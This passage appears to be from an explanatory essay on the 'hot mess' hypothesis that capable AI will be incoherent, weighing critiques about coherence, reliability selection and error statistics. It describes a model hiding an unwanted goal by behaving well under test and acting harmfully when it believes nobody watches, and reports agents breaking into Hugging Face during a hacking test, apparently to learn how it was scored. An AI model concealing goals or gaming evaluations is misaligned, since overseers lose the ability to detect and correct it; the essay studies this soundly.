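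Another participant in the discussion of the critique suggests that a powerful agent might not bother to become coherent, because it could spend that effort on pursuing its goals instead. An intelligent agent might tolerate its own contradictions and still overpower a more coherent but less intelligent one. The exception is an agent whose goals have no upper limit, which has more to gain from investing in coherence first.

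### What companies select for

Another objection to the hot mess hypothesis is that it ignores what AI companies are trying to build. One commenter on the critique calls the premise ridiculous because the industry is eager to make models that stay on track for longer and longer. According to a follow-up comment, a system could be brilliant at every kind of problem people have already solved and still be unable to break a new problem down into familiar ones. Such a system could be very intelligent without being able to sustain the long chains of work that companies want.

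Small differences in reliability matter a lot on long tasks. If a job takes 200 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only about 13% of such jobs. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 82%. A company that selects models for finishing such jobs will therefore favor ones that make fewer mistakes or correct them.

The commenters offer no evidence about how companies train their models, though the growth in METR's time horizons fits their claim. Their objection is a strong argument against the idea that capable systems will be too erratic to carry out a plan, but it gives much less support to the idea that these systems will be supercoherent. A model that completes 100 long jobs for 100 customers has served 100 different goals, and selecting models for finishing jobs doesn't require those goals to be consistent with one another.

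Some people who discussed the question in 2026 therefore expect different kinds of coherence to diverge as AI systems improve. The commenter who mentioned the anthill also thinks Google has become less coherent as it has grown, and proposes separate names for two kinds of coherence. Google would have lost "relative coherence", or how well its parts work together, but could still have gained "absolute coherence", the ability to coordinate many things at all.

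The ability to keep a secret may also be separate from the ability to work reliably. Developers could train a model to deny that it knows who won an election, then test whether others can still get the answer out of it. One researcher who works on such tests expects that getting the answer out will remain fairly easy, and sees no reason why smarter models should be much better at hiding what they know. If so, a future model might work reliably for weeks and still be bad at concealing a goal. That would be good news, because concealed goals are the hardest thing to detect from error statistics.

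### A goal that stays hidden during the test

Researchers can calculate error-incoherence only against a target they chose. If a model has an unwanted goal and has worked out that it should behave well during tests, it will mostly hit the researchers' target, and its few errors will be ordinary mistakes.

Suppose such a model answers 990 two-option questions, with a 2% chance of a random slip on each. Its error-incoherence in the Brier version is 0.98, so almost all of its error looks like inconsistency. If the test also includes ten situations in which the model believes that nobody is watching, and it takes the harmful option every time, the score falls only to 0.65. Most of the error is still variance, although only the ten consistent failures reveal the hidden goal.

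The critique makes this objection, arguing that deceptive schemers would look "incoherent" but friendly while researchers were measuring them. This fits Sohl-Dickstein's own view that a supercoherent system could seem cooperative at first. If he is right, we would expect to find only random errors in such a system before it stopped cooperating.

One commenter defends the measure by arguing that variable failures are some evidence that a system is confused rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. A competent machine with the wrong goal will take whichever action best serves that goal, so unless acting randomly helps, it will act the same way each time and fail in the same way. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a platform game, and it learned to run to the right instead. A machine whose goal changed at random each day would not be much of a threat, because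 it would keep abandoning its work. Confused machines, by contrast, have no particular reason to fail consistently.

The defence and the objection are compatible. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system is openly pursuing a wrong goal and a 90% chance that it is only confused. You also think there is a 20% chance that its failures would vary between attempts if it had the wrong goal, and a 60% chance if it were confused. Seeing variable failures then lowers the chance of a wrong goal from 10% to about 4%. But if a system with a wrong goal would hide it, its failures during tests should vary as much as a confused system's. The chance of variable failures is then 60% either way, so seeing them leaves the chance of a wrong goal at 10%.

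The commenter thinks the direction of the evidence is clear but calls it extremely weak as a guide to much more capable AI, which seems fair. The results could still be indirect evidence against a hidden goal if they showed that models generally learn the right aim before they learn to pursue it well. The critic wants a reason to think this would hold for a superintelligent system, but neither the paper nor its defenders give much of one.

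Real failures can also show both bias and variance. In August 2026, METR reported on how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking test. It found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored, while hundreds of others had not. The agents that joined competently pursued a shared aim, which looks like bias, but copies of the same kind of agent behaved differently, which looks like variance.

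### A human word for a technical property

A commenter objected to the name "incoherence" by citing a 1976 essay in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers against naming technical properties after human ones.

His warning also applies to the risk argument. Decision theorists use "coherent" to describe preferences that don't lead to pointless losses. Outside decision theory, the word also suggests single-mindedness, which isn't part of the mathematical definition. Inferring "it will pursue one goal relentlessly" from "it won't trade in circles" is the same kind of mistake as inferring "it has no goals" from "its errors vary".

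The critique suggests that the paper's case would be easier to judge without the words "coherence" and "incoherence". The safety claim would become: "On hard tasks, more of a model's error comes from differences between attempts, so a superintelligent machine probably won't pursue a wrong goal effectively." The danger claim would become: "An agent that trades in circles loses money, so a superintelligent machine will pursue its goal at any cost." Put this way, the safety claim needs evidence about how much a machine can achieve despite its errors, and the danger claim needs evidence about what the machine will want and how strongly.
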